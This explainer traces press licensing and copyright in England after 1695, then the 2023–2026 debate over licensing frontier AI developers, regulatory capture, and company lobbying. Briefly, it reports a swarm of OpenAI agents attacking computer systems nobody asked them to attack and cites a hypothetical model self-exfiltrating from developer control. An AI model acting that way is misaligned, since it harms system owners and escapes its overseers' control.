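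Both agree that the bill did not protect the ownership of copies. Four days after the Commons ordered it, the Master of the Stationers' Company called an emergency meeting, and the Company warned in a petition that its members and many widows would be "utterly ruined". The bishops and the Court also complained that the bill failed to secure property. Clarke and Freke thought each group had a different reason for complaining. The Court wanted to keep its power to grant patents, and the Stationers wanted their register to decide who owned what. They supposed the bishops were joining in because property was "a very popular word, which Licensor is not."

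Lord Somers, a leading Whig minister, first pressed Clarke's group to introduce the bill, and then led the Lords' attempt to revive the old Act. Nobody knows why he changed sides. The bill was still in committee when the session ended. Deazley thinks it failed mainly because it did not protect copies.

Clarke and Robert Harley got permission to introduce another bill that November. It would have allowed presses in York, Bristol and Norwich if their owners registered them, and elsewhere by special licence. The Stationers, the Church and the Crown each disliked part of it, and it failed too. Kazan reports nine press bills between May 1695 and 1710, none of which passed the Commons. Deazley counts twelve attempts at some kind of regulation in the ten years after the lapse, one of which succeeded and became a law against blasphemy.

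Objections to monopoly were therefore an important cause of the lapse, but they were not enough on their own. Members of the Commons could support them whatever they thought of censorship, and the expiry clause let one House end licensing by refusing to renew it. The Stationers then helped prevent its return by opposing a new press law that did not protect their copies. The old system had survived because it gave both the government and the Company something they wanted, but after 1695 nobody found terms that suited the government, the Company and the Commons.

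### More presses, and a newspaper trade

The clearest change was in the number of presses. Kazan, citing Goldie and Kemp, gives London 50 presses in 1695 and 150 in 1705.

The first of these figures, 50, looks low. London already had 53 presses in 1583, when it was a much smaller city. Child, writing on the Company's decline, counts 35 master printers in 1668. At the 1583 average of 2.3 presses a house, they would have owned about 80. The figure of 50 may be a count of printing houses. If so, and if the later figure counts presses, the number of presses did not triple. It very likely rose, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

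Child's figures also show that the legal limit on master printers was never as strict in practice as it was in law. London had sixty or seventy masters in 1660, and in 1662 Parliament ordered the number reduced to twenty. In 1668 there were still nearly twice that many, even though the Plague and the Great Fire had closed many shops. Some of the presses that appeared after 1695 may have been operating secretly before then.

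The change is easier to see outside London, where the Act had allowed presses only in York, Oxford and Cambridge. A printer was at work in Bristol in May 1695, the month the Act expired. Shrewsbury had a press by 1696 and Exeter by 1698. Norwich was also among the early centres, according to *Quaker Printers, 1750-1850*, and printers soon moved on to smaller towns.

Newspapers grew fastest. At the start of 1695 the only one was the official *London Gazette*. By the end of the year the *Post Boy*, the *Flying Post* and the *Post Man* were competing with it. Weekly newspaper sales reached 44,000 copies in 1704, and by the mid-1720s there were about two dozen provincial papers. The lapse of the Act was one cause. Another was demand for news, since England held nine general elections between 1695 and 1713 and was at war for much of that time. Under the old Act, printers in Bristol and Exeter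 could not lawfully have met that demand.

Printers were still not free to publish what they liked. In May 1695 the Lords Justices, who governed while the King was abroad, declared that seditious libel remained a crime at common law. Secretaries of state went on issuing warrants to arrest suspects, and either House of Parliament could punish a printer for reporting its debates. But the government now had to act after publication, when copies were already circulating.

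### Who owned the books

After 1695 anyone could own a press, but the valuable titles still belonged to the people who had owned them before, so a printer in Exeter could not safely print Shakespeare or Milton. He could start a newspaper, because each issue was a new text that no established bookseller owned. This is partly why newspapers grew so quickly.

For fifteen years after the lapse, the London booksellers protected those titles by agreement, with no statute behind them. They divided the ownership of a valuable book into shares, which spread the cost of an edition and gave many firms a reason not to deal in pirated copies. By 1718 they were trading these shares at auctions open only to invited booksellers, so a provincial printer could not bid even if he had enough money.

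They also kept asking Parliament for a law, and in 1710 they got the Statute of Anne, which gave them less than they had wanted. Copyright in a new book lasted fourteen years, with fourteen more if the author was still alive. Books already in print had a single term of twenty-one years, ending in 1731. Anyone could own a copyright, including an author. The statute also left people free to import Greek and Latin books printed abroad, which dealt with Locke's main complaint.

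The booksellers then argued that an author's property at common law lasted forever, and that the statute had only added penalties to this older right. Authors could sell the right to booksellers, so under this theory the booksellers who held the old titles would have kept them. Their lawyer in *Tonson v. Collins* (1762), William Blackstone, based part of the case on Locke's theory that people own what they make by their labour. Deazley doubts that Locke would have agreed, since Locke had called a perpetual right to print unreasonable and harmful to learning.

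The Court of King's Bench accepted the booksellers' theory in *Millar v. Taylor* (1769). Five years later the House of Lords rejected it in *Donaldson v. Becket*, a case about James Thomson's poem *The Seasons*. Alexander Donaldson was an Edinburgh bookseller who sold cheap reprints in London. The London booksellers immediately asked Parliament for a new law to protect them, but the Lords rejected the bill. Harrington had correctly predicted in 1693 that there would be years of lawsuits over copies.

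William St Clair argues in *The Reading Nation in the Romantic Period* (2004) that the House of Lords' 1774 decision transformed the market for older books. Publishers issued dead authors' works in large, cheap editions, while new books, still in copyright, remained expensive. If cheaper paper or better presses had lowered prices, new books should have become cheaper too. John Bell's *Poets of Great Britain*, begun in 1777, offered a poet's work in small volumes at 1s 6d each. About forty London booksellers responded with a rival collection, for which Samuel Johnson wrote his *Lives of the Poets*. One of them, Edward Dilly, still described the old poets as the London trade's literary property three years after the Lords had rejected that claim.

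Thomas Bonnell, a historian of these collections, thinks St Clair makes 1774 too sharp a break. Printers in Glasgow had begun a cheap series of English poets in 1765, and the Scottish courts had rejected perpetual copyright in 1773. Reprinting was therefore growing before the Lords' decision, at least in Scotland. This weakens the claim that one judgment created the market for cheap classics, but not the link between ownership and price, because the early reprints came from the part of Britain where the London booksellers' claims were hardest to enforce.

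The Stationers kept their almanac monopoly even longer, for eighty years after licensing ended. The lapse removed the Act's penalties for infringing a patent, but the patents themselves came from the Crown, so they survived it. Harrington had written in 1693 that they would "rest upon their own Bottom" without the Act. In the 1770s the bookseller Thomas Carnan published his own almanacs, and the Company sued. In *Stationers' Company v. Carnan* (1775), the judges held that the Crown had no power to grant such a monopoly. Lord North's government tried to restore it by statute in 1779, but the Commons refused. After Carnan died in 1788, the Company bought his almanacs.

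## Who has proposed licensing AI developers, and what do critics say?

Most of the argument over licensing AI developers goes back to four proposals published between May and September 2023. They came from the head of OpenAI, from Microsoft, from a group of policy researchers and from two senators. Each would have let the government refuse permission for a powerful AI model.

### The proposals of 2023

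Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. He proposed a new agency, American or global, that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards", according to Cheddar's *ChatGPT's chief testifies before Congress*. He said little about what the agency should refuse, and his main example, as SecurityWeek reported, was a model that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", that is, copy itself and escape its developer's control. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman asked for less, suggesting either licensing or registration for models above a capability threshold.

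Senators from both parties supported a federal AI agency, including Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) shows that the other two witnesses were more guarded. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, also wanted an agency, but warned that a badly run one might keep out small companies and change nothing else. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI to a new agency.

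Nine days later Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which proposed a new agency to license the developers of highly capable models. A developer would notify the agency before a large training run, look for dangerous capabilities and have outside experts test the model. The agency could then restrict the model's release according to the risk. Microsoft also wanted licences for the data centres that ran these models, and it was already one of the largest data centre operators.

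The most detailed case for licensing came in July from Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They proposed a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop one. To get a deployment licence, a company would have to show that it met safety standards, much as a drug company must test a drug before selling it. If a model posed severe risks that nobody could reliably reduce, the company should not deploy it. A development licence might require good security against theft and a risk assessment before training began. They left open which agency should issue the licences.

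Anderljung and colleagues thought licences were justified only for the riskiest AI work, once there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker rules looked inadequate. They did not want to license the models of 2023. They also named the two dangers that critics stress, that regulators who know less than the companies they supervise are easier to capture and that licensing could centralise power in the companies that hold licences. Seven of the 24 authors listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft as an affiliation, though according to the paper, authorship did not mean endorsing every claim.

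Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the subcommittee that had heard Altman. In September they published a short framework for a law. An independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules to guard against capture.

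The senators' proposal was the broadest of the four. It would have covered models like GPT-4, which was already on sale, and facial recognition software, which companies much smaller than OpenAI make. It therefore gave critics worried about small firms more reason for concern than the proposal from Anderljung and colleagues did.

### The argument about competition

The critics' best-known argument has five steps:

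1. The leading AI companies want the government to regulate AI.
2. They can shape the rules, because officials depend on their expertise.
3. They can afford to comply.
4. Start-ups, university groups and people who publish open models cannot.
5. Licensing would therefore protect the leading companies from their rivals.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a version of this argument in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, and said the bootleggers were the chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI vendors. He cited the American banking reform of 2010 as a precedent. He wrote that reformers had wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but the same banks had since grown much larger.

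Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research group, told the *Australian Financial Review* that October that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI. He said they were spreading fear of human extinction, which lobbyists used to argue for laws that would damage open-source developers. In a post on X the same month, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. He predicted that if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI.

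Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, objected on the day of Altman's testimony. In *Here Come the Code Cops* (2023), he warned that the hearing could lead to a Food and Drug Administration for algorithms and to occupational licensing for AI. His warning is close to Stigler's original theory of occupational licences.

Most of these critics had commercial interests too. Andreessen and Ng invested in AI start-ups, and LeCun's employer released its models' weights for free. These interests are no better a reason to dismiss the critics' argument than OpenAI's interests are to dismiss Altman's.

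The first step was well supported in May 2023, when OpenAI and Microsoft had both just called for licensing. But IBM and Meta were also large incumbents, and IBM's witness and Meta's chief scientist opposed the idea. Altman also changed his position, and by May 2025 he was asking the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). The evidence from 2023 therefore shows at most that *some* leading companies wanted licensing at the time.

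The second step is hard to dispute, since Anderljung and colleagues concede that regulators would need expertise that is mostly inside the companies. The argument depends most on the fourth step, that rivals could not afford a licence, and whether that is true depends on which rivals would need one.

Anderljung and colleagues considered a threshold of 10^26 computational operations. They noted that because computing power is expensive, such a threshold roughly tracks a developer's ability to pay for compliance. A start-up that trained a model below the threshold would not need a licence.

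Critics can answer that thresholds don't stay fixed. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warned of "regulatory creep", in which officials gradually extend the list of dangerous capabilities. They also noted that one developer could publish a model just below the threshold and another could train it a little further, taking the total computation above the threshold. The second developer might be small and would have paid for only a fraction of that computation.

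### Objections that do not depend on competition

One objection to licensing applies even if licensing would leave plenty of competition. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (June 2023), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the cost of training a capable model would keep falling. More people would then be able to build one without permission, and stopping them all would take drastic enforcement. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought concentration was a safety risk, because if thousands of products rely on the same few models, a flaw in one model becomes a flaw in all the products built on it.

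Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that their plan assumes advanced models will remain expensive to train. They write that if millions of people could build one, governments might do better to regulate how people use AI and to defend against dangerous uses.

The practical objection is in tension with the argument about competition, because a licence would not protect incumbents from unlicensed developers if they could easily evade the rules. Both objections could still be partly right, since a licence might burden start-ups that obeyed the law while doing little about developers who ignored it or worked abroad. But a critic who relies on both should explain which rivals the licence would stop.

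Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, was more concerned with political power. Anderljung and colleagues had thanked him for feedback on their paper, and that July he published a long reply, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. Howard pointed out that a company with a model's weights can do far more with it than a customer who can only send it questions. Licensing would give full access to a few companies and governments and limited access to everyone else. If AI became as powerful as supporters of licensing expected, he argued, this gap would itself be dangerous, and people who wanted power would try to take control of the licensed companies. He thought governments should regulate uses of AI instead of its development.

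Thierer raised a related worry about Microsoft's plan, which he saw as the start of a battle over control of computing. Both objections apply even if no one has captured the regulator, because an honest agency that followed its rules would still decide who could have the most capable models.

Howard's argument is strongest if wide access to powerful AI helps defenders more than attackers. He expected that it would, because most people want to protect their society. Anderljung and colleagues listed the balance between attack and defence among their main uncertainties. A model that helped many people find flaws in their own software might be worth sharing widely even if criminals had it too. The case for sharing a model that helped people make a new pathogen would be much weaker, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than correcting a program.

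### How the proposers answered

Altman told the senators that he did not want to slow down small companies, open-source projects or smaller-scale researchers. A high licensing threshold was supposed to exempt them. Anderljung and colleagues added that governments could subsidise compliance for smaller organisations that did need a licence. They also expected some small firms to benefit, since a company can build products on another developer's model with more confidence if that developer has already dealt with the worst dangers.

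They suggested guarding against capture by involving many interest groups in writing the rules, using independent experts, rotating regulators between roles and making them wait before taking jobs in the industry. They also wanted a separate power to stop licensed companies from abusing a dominant position. They proposed less to address Howard's worry. They accepted that officials could abuse the power to restrict AI, especially under a corrupt or authoritarian government, and said the issue needed more thorough treatment.

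These are reasonable safeguards, but a legislature could adopt the licence and leave them out. Critics tend to err the other way and assume the licence will be badly designed. Neither side can show how a licence would affect competition without knowing its threshold, its price and the conditions for refusal.

Anderljung and colleagues also pointed out that governments already license air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. The comparison shows that licensing can work in a technical industry, but not that it leaves competition unharmed. Their more basic reply is that slower innovation has to be weighed against the harm that unregulated models might do. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely could accept the whole argument about competition and still support licensing.

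### Licences and their alternatives in 2026

Congress has not enacted any of the 2023 proposals. Newer bills rely mostly on other powers, which people often also call licensing. Unlike a true licence, these powers let a company go ahead if the government never replies to its application.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, contains nearly every alternative to licensing. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it with Democrat Lori Trahan and four other sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent it to two committees on 23 July. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million over three years.

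Such a company could not lawfully develop or deploy a frontier model without filing a current statement and paying a fee. The statement lists only the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, and no official has to approve it, so the requirement only resembles a licence. The penalty for failing to file is $10,000 a day.

The company would also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, hire an outside auditor every year to check that it followed the framework, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether their precautions were good enough. That organisation would report at least every six months.

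The bill would require licences for these verifiers instead of the developers. A verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. It could not stop a release itself, but it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce to an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or use inside the company. A catastrophe here means a single incident in which a listed danger, such as help with a biological weapon, kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

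Rep. Obernolte's office argued that tying the rules to AI spending would leave smaller innovators free to build. The bill also guards against regulatory creep by letting officials raise its thresholds but never lower them. This protects small firms but weakens safety. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a computing threshold might need to *fall* over time, because better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of computation.

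The Senate draft relied on a power to block releases. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led the talks, according to Stan. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that companies would also have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Four days later, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

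Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which appeared in the first week of December, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The paper compares it with two House plans: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues describe only Schiff's bill as a full licensing regime.

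| Power | What the developer must do | If the government does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Licence** | Get approval before release | The model cannot come out | MONITOR Act |
| **Registration** | File details about the company | The developer can go ahead | FRONTIER Act of July 2026 |
| **Audit** | Pay an outsider to check its precautions | The developer can go ahead | FRONTIER Act of July 2026 |
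| **Reporting** | Publish safety plans and report incidents | The developer can go ahead | State laws in California, New York and Illinois |
| **Power to block** | Obey an order if one comes | The developer can go ahead | Senate draft; emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act |

A power to block releases can work almost like a licence, because a company that expects officials to block any release they dislike will ask them first.

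### What the government did in June 2026

The US government restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026, but only Anthropic is known to have received a formal order.

Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), planned a voluntary system in which companies would give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Some people involved in drafting the order had wanted mandatory reviews, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed for the clause against compulsory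 licensing.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both models from foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic then disabled the models for every customer. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June. These dates come from the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

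Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to the models, including its own foreign employees. The letter did not forbid Anthropic to develop the models or to offer them only to Americans, but in practice no customer could use either model at first. Reddie's *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos, but major questions remain* (2026) reports that in late June the department let Anthropic give a list of trusted partners access to Mythos 5 without a licence. Fable 5 stayed unavailable until the department lifted the whole restriction.

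The letter's legal basis was doubtful. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, although the letter covered foreigners from every country. The department also cited a statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

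Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if it *releases* the technology. A person who sends Fable a question gets an answer and never sees the model's weights or code. The department had also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on a large number of its answers. The Harvard essay found this unconvincing, because the rules do not treat sharing a program's machine-readable form as a release either, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

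Members of Congress questioned the department's authority in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls at the department, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that no review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

OpenAI's case was less formal. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. OpenAI confirmed the request in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* and said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The government dropped the limits in early July after the Commerce Department had tested the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions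 on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

A request needs no legal basis, but this one may have carried a threat. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites unnamed sources who said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman to warn him against a public release without approval. Anthropic had received an order even though it showed its model to the government before release and worked with officials on the risks. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) questions how voluntary the review can be after that.

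### Does any country license frontier developers?

As of early December 2026, no country's law appears to require a company to hold a licence to develop frontier models. The United States has no such statute, although its government has shown that it can keep a model off the market. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

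The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report incidents. Developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, but the Commission can later restrict it or order its withdrawal.

China comes closest to licensing AI developers, though in effect it licenses only their public services. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a chatbot or similar service capable of influencing public opinion. Officials have tested models' answers, including on political subjects, before letting a service open. The rules apply to small models as well as frontier ones, but they exempt models that aren't offered to the public in China, so a company can train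 a frontier model without a licence.

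## What have AI companies asked governments for?

The critics start from the claim that the leading AI companies want to be regulated. OpenAI and Microsoft did propose licences in 2023, but no bill existed then, so the proposals put little burden on them. Once legislators drafted rules, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta usually asked for lighter ones. Anthropic often supported new rules, though it too asked for changes and never proposed a licence in the strict sense.

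### Positions on actual laws

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. That year California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but a year later he signed SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Congress has debated pre-emption, which would override state AI laws with a federal one. None of these measures included a licence requirement for developers.

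The table lists some of the companies' positions, mostly from their own letters, submissions and essays. The press reported two of the lobbying efforts. In June 2023, *TIME* published OpenAI's paper on the AI Act and described similar arguments by Google and Microsoft. In June 2025, the *Financial Times* reported the campaign for a ban on state laws.

| Date | Company | Measure | What it wanted | Direction |
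|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | OpenAI | EU AI Act | General-purpose models such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in themselves | Mainly on others |
| By 2023 | Google, Microsoft | EU AI Act | The heaviest duties should fall on firms that put a model to a risky use | Mainly on others |
| Summer 2024 | Google, Meta | SB 1047 | Opposed the bill | Weaker |
| July 2024 | Anthropic | SB 1047 | Drop the planned state regulator and most penalties that applied before any harm | Weaker |
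| August 2024 | Anthropic | SB 1047 | Said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs | Stricter |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | SB 1047 | Opposed the bill and wanted Congress to act instead | Weaker |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Pre-emption | Relief from state laws for companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government | Weaker |
| March 2025 | Google | Pre-emption | Federal law should override state rules for frontier models | Weaker |
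| June 2025 | Google, Meta, Microsoft | Pre-emption | A ten-year ban on state AI laws | Weaker |
| June 2025 | Anthropic | Pre-emption | No ten-year ban; a federal transparency standard | Stricter |
| July 2025 | Meta | EU AI Act | Refused to sign the code of practice for general-purpose models, which the other four signed | Weaker |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | SB 53 | California should accept compliance with European or federal arrangements instead | Weaker |
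| September 2025 | Anthropic | SB 53 | Endorsed the bill | Stricter |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Federal law | Compulsory outside testing and a power to block releases | Stricter |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Federal law | A federal framework with consistent safety requirements | Unclear |

OpenAI sent its paper to European officials eight months before Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Under the approach OpenAI favoured in Europe, a small firm that used GPT-3 to sort job applications would have had heavy duties and OpenAI would have had few. The two positions are consistent if only future, more dangerous models needed a licence. But the European rules were about to apply to OpenAI's products, whereas the American agency was only an idea.

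In its first letter on SB 1047, Anthropic asked California not to create a regulator. This is awkward for the critics, because a company that hoped a regulator would protect it would presumably have wanted one. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's caution in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing that laws passed in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois.

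By June 2026 Amodei thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules. Under his proposal, models above a compute threshold would have to undergo outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A public agency or a government-authorised private organisation could do the testing, and the government could then block a model that presented unacceptable risks.

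This proposal comes close to a licence because developers could not skip the test, but it does not say that a model must stay off the market until an official approves it. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, objected that any such agency would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. He predicted long queues of models waiting for approval (Fortune, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argued in its headline that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition".

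OpenAI's position in 2026 is harder to classify. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it said in a report published in early June that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately decide the rules. In September Altman welcomed a federal framework with "consistent safety requirements". A single national standard could be stricter than the state laws, or it could replace them with weaker rules.

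Some requests targeted competitors. Amodei lists export controls on advanced chips among the policies that safety advocates, including Anthropic, have supported. These controls slow Chinese laboratories and put little burden on Anthropic. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the American government to consider banning Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. Both companies cited national security, which may be a good reason, but these requests fit the critics' theory better than anything Anthropic or OpenAI said about SB 53. However, they were requests for trade restrictions, which would not have required an American start-up to get permission to build a model.

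### Political spending

Election spending may be a better guide to what companies want than letters to governors, which take little effort. Most of the early money went toward opposing strict state regulation. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs can spend without limit on elections but cannot coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's frontier-AI law and was running for Congress.

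Meta put $45 million into its own committee working across the states and $20 million into another for California. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The group's founders, two former members of Congress, had planned to raise $50 million in all.

On these figures, Leading the Future and Meta had committed at least $165 million, about eight times as much as Anthropic. These were opening commitments, so the ratio may be different in the totals for the 2026 elections. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donations don't establish OpenAI's corporate position. Amodei has since promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals on model testing and job losses.

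The political spending fits both accounts of capture. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz paid to prevent rules, while Anthropic, a market leader, paid to elect people who would write them. But the amounts spent don't show whether the money changed any legislator's vote.

### What researchers have measured

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and two co-authors asked 17 experts on AI policy what regulatory capture would look like in the United States and how AI companies might bring it about. The experts worried mainly about no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasised some goals at the expense of others.

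Fifteen of the 17 experts mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine the management of information. Seven mentioned the companies' prestige, and seven their influence over the media. These counts do not measure how often companies used each channel or whether it worked. The experts may also share the same mistakes if they follow the same news and attend the same meetings.

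In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (*AI & Society*, 2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues on theoretical grounds that AI regulation is especially easy to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) summarises his three reasons: the technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. These plausibly explain why a safety regulator would be vulnerable, but companies could use that weakness either to keep rivals out or to loosen the rules.

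The largest of these studies, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), lists 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, bribery, sponsorship of research, and "revolving door" moves between government and industry. It counts 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, all but 11 of which contained at least one.

The study drew 25 of its articles at random from 100 that researchers had collected in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the researchers' collection but only 3 percent of the Reuters stories, and the revolving door appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent, respectively. People who are worried about capture tend to save articles about it, so the Reuters figures are the better guide to ordinary coverage.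 Even those figures cover only what journalists reported, and much lobbying happens in private.

The labels also depended heavily on judgment. Two researchers read each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and overlapped on another 44, but had no mechanism in common for 35. They then discussed each disagreement and agreed on final labels. Discussion can correct careless mistakes, but another pair of readers might have reached a different total.

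Some of the mechanisms would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. A company that ignores copyright law may do great harm without changing what any regulator does. The list also omits companies that ask for *stricter* rules to burden their rivals. A reader could have labelled Altman's 2023 testimony as lobbying or hype, but not as an attempt to raise an entry barrier. Because the study looked mostly for one kind of capture, it could not have shown which kind is more common.

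Its findings on the arguments used to justify capture are more informative. The most frequent argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the 100 articles. The next most frequent, complaints about red tape, appeared in 15. Both are arguments for fewer rules. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. To show that a company caused a policy, a researcher would need evidence closer to the Stationers' petition of May 1586: a dated request, the officials' reasons for acting, and some idea of what they would have done without the request.

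### The call to slow down

In the autumn of 2026, the debate shifted from laws to agreements between the companies. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories had signed a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Altman said on a podcast that developers might "have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

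*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) proposed a three-step plan. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Amodei considered the plan urgent because AI was increasingly helping to build better AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

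The second step raised a legal problem because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If two companies agreed to hold back better models for six months, their customers would pay the same subscriptions for a worse product. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), Amodei said that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption.

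By October the request had apparently grown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Amodei's plan included both a conversation about testing methods and an agreement on how fast to improve, and the conversation is much easier to defend.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the companies needed any exemption. A June essay in Lawfare argued that uncertainty about antitrust law was discouraging useful cooperation on safety, and that the problem was most acute for a coordinated pause. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* replied that existing law left more room for joint safety work than the debate suggested. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors the question in November.

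### Was it a cartel?

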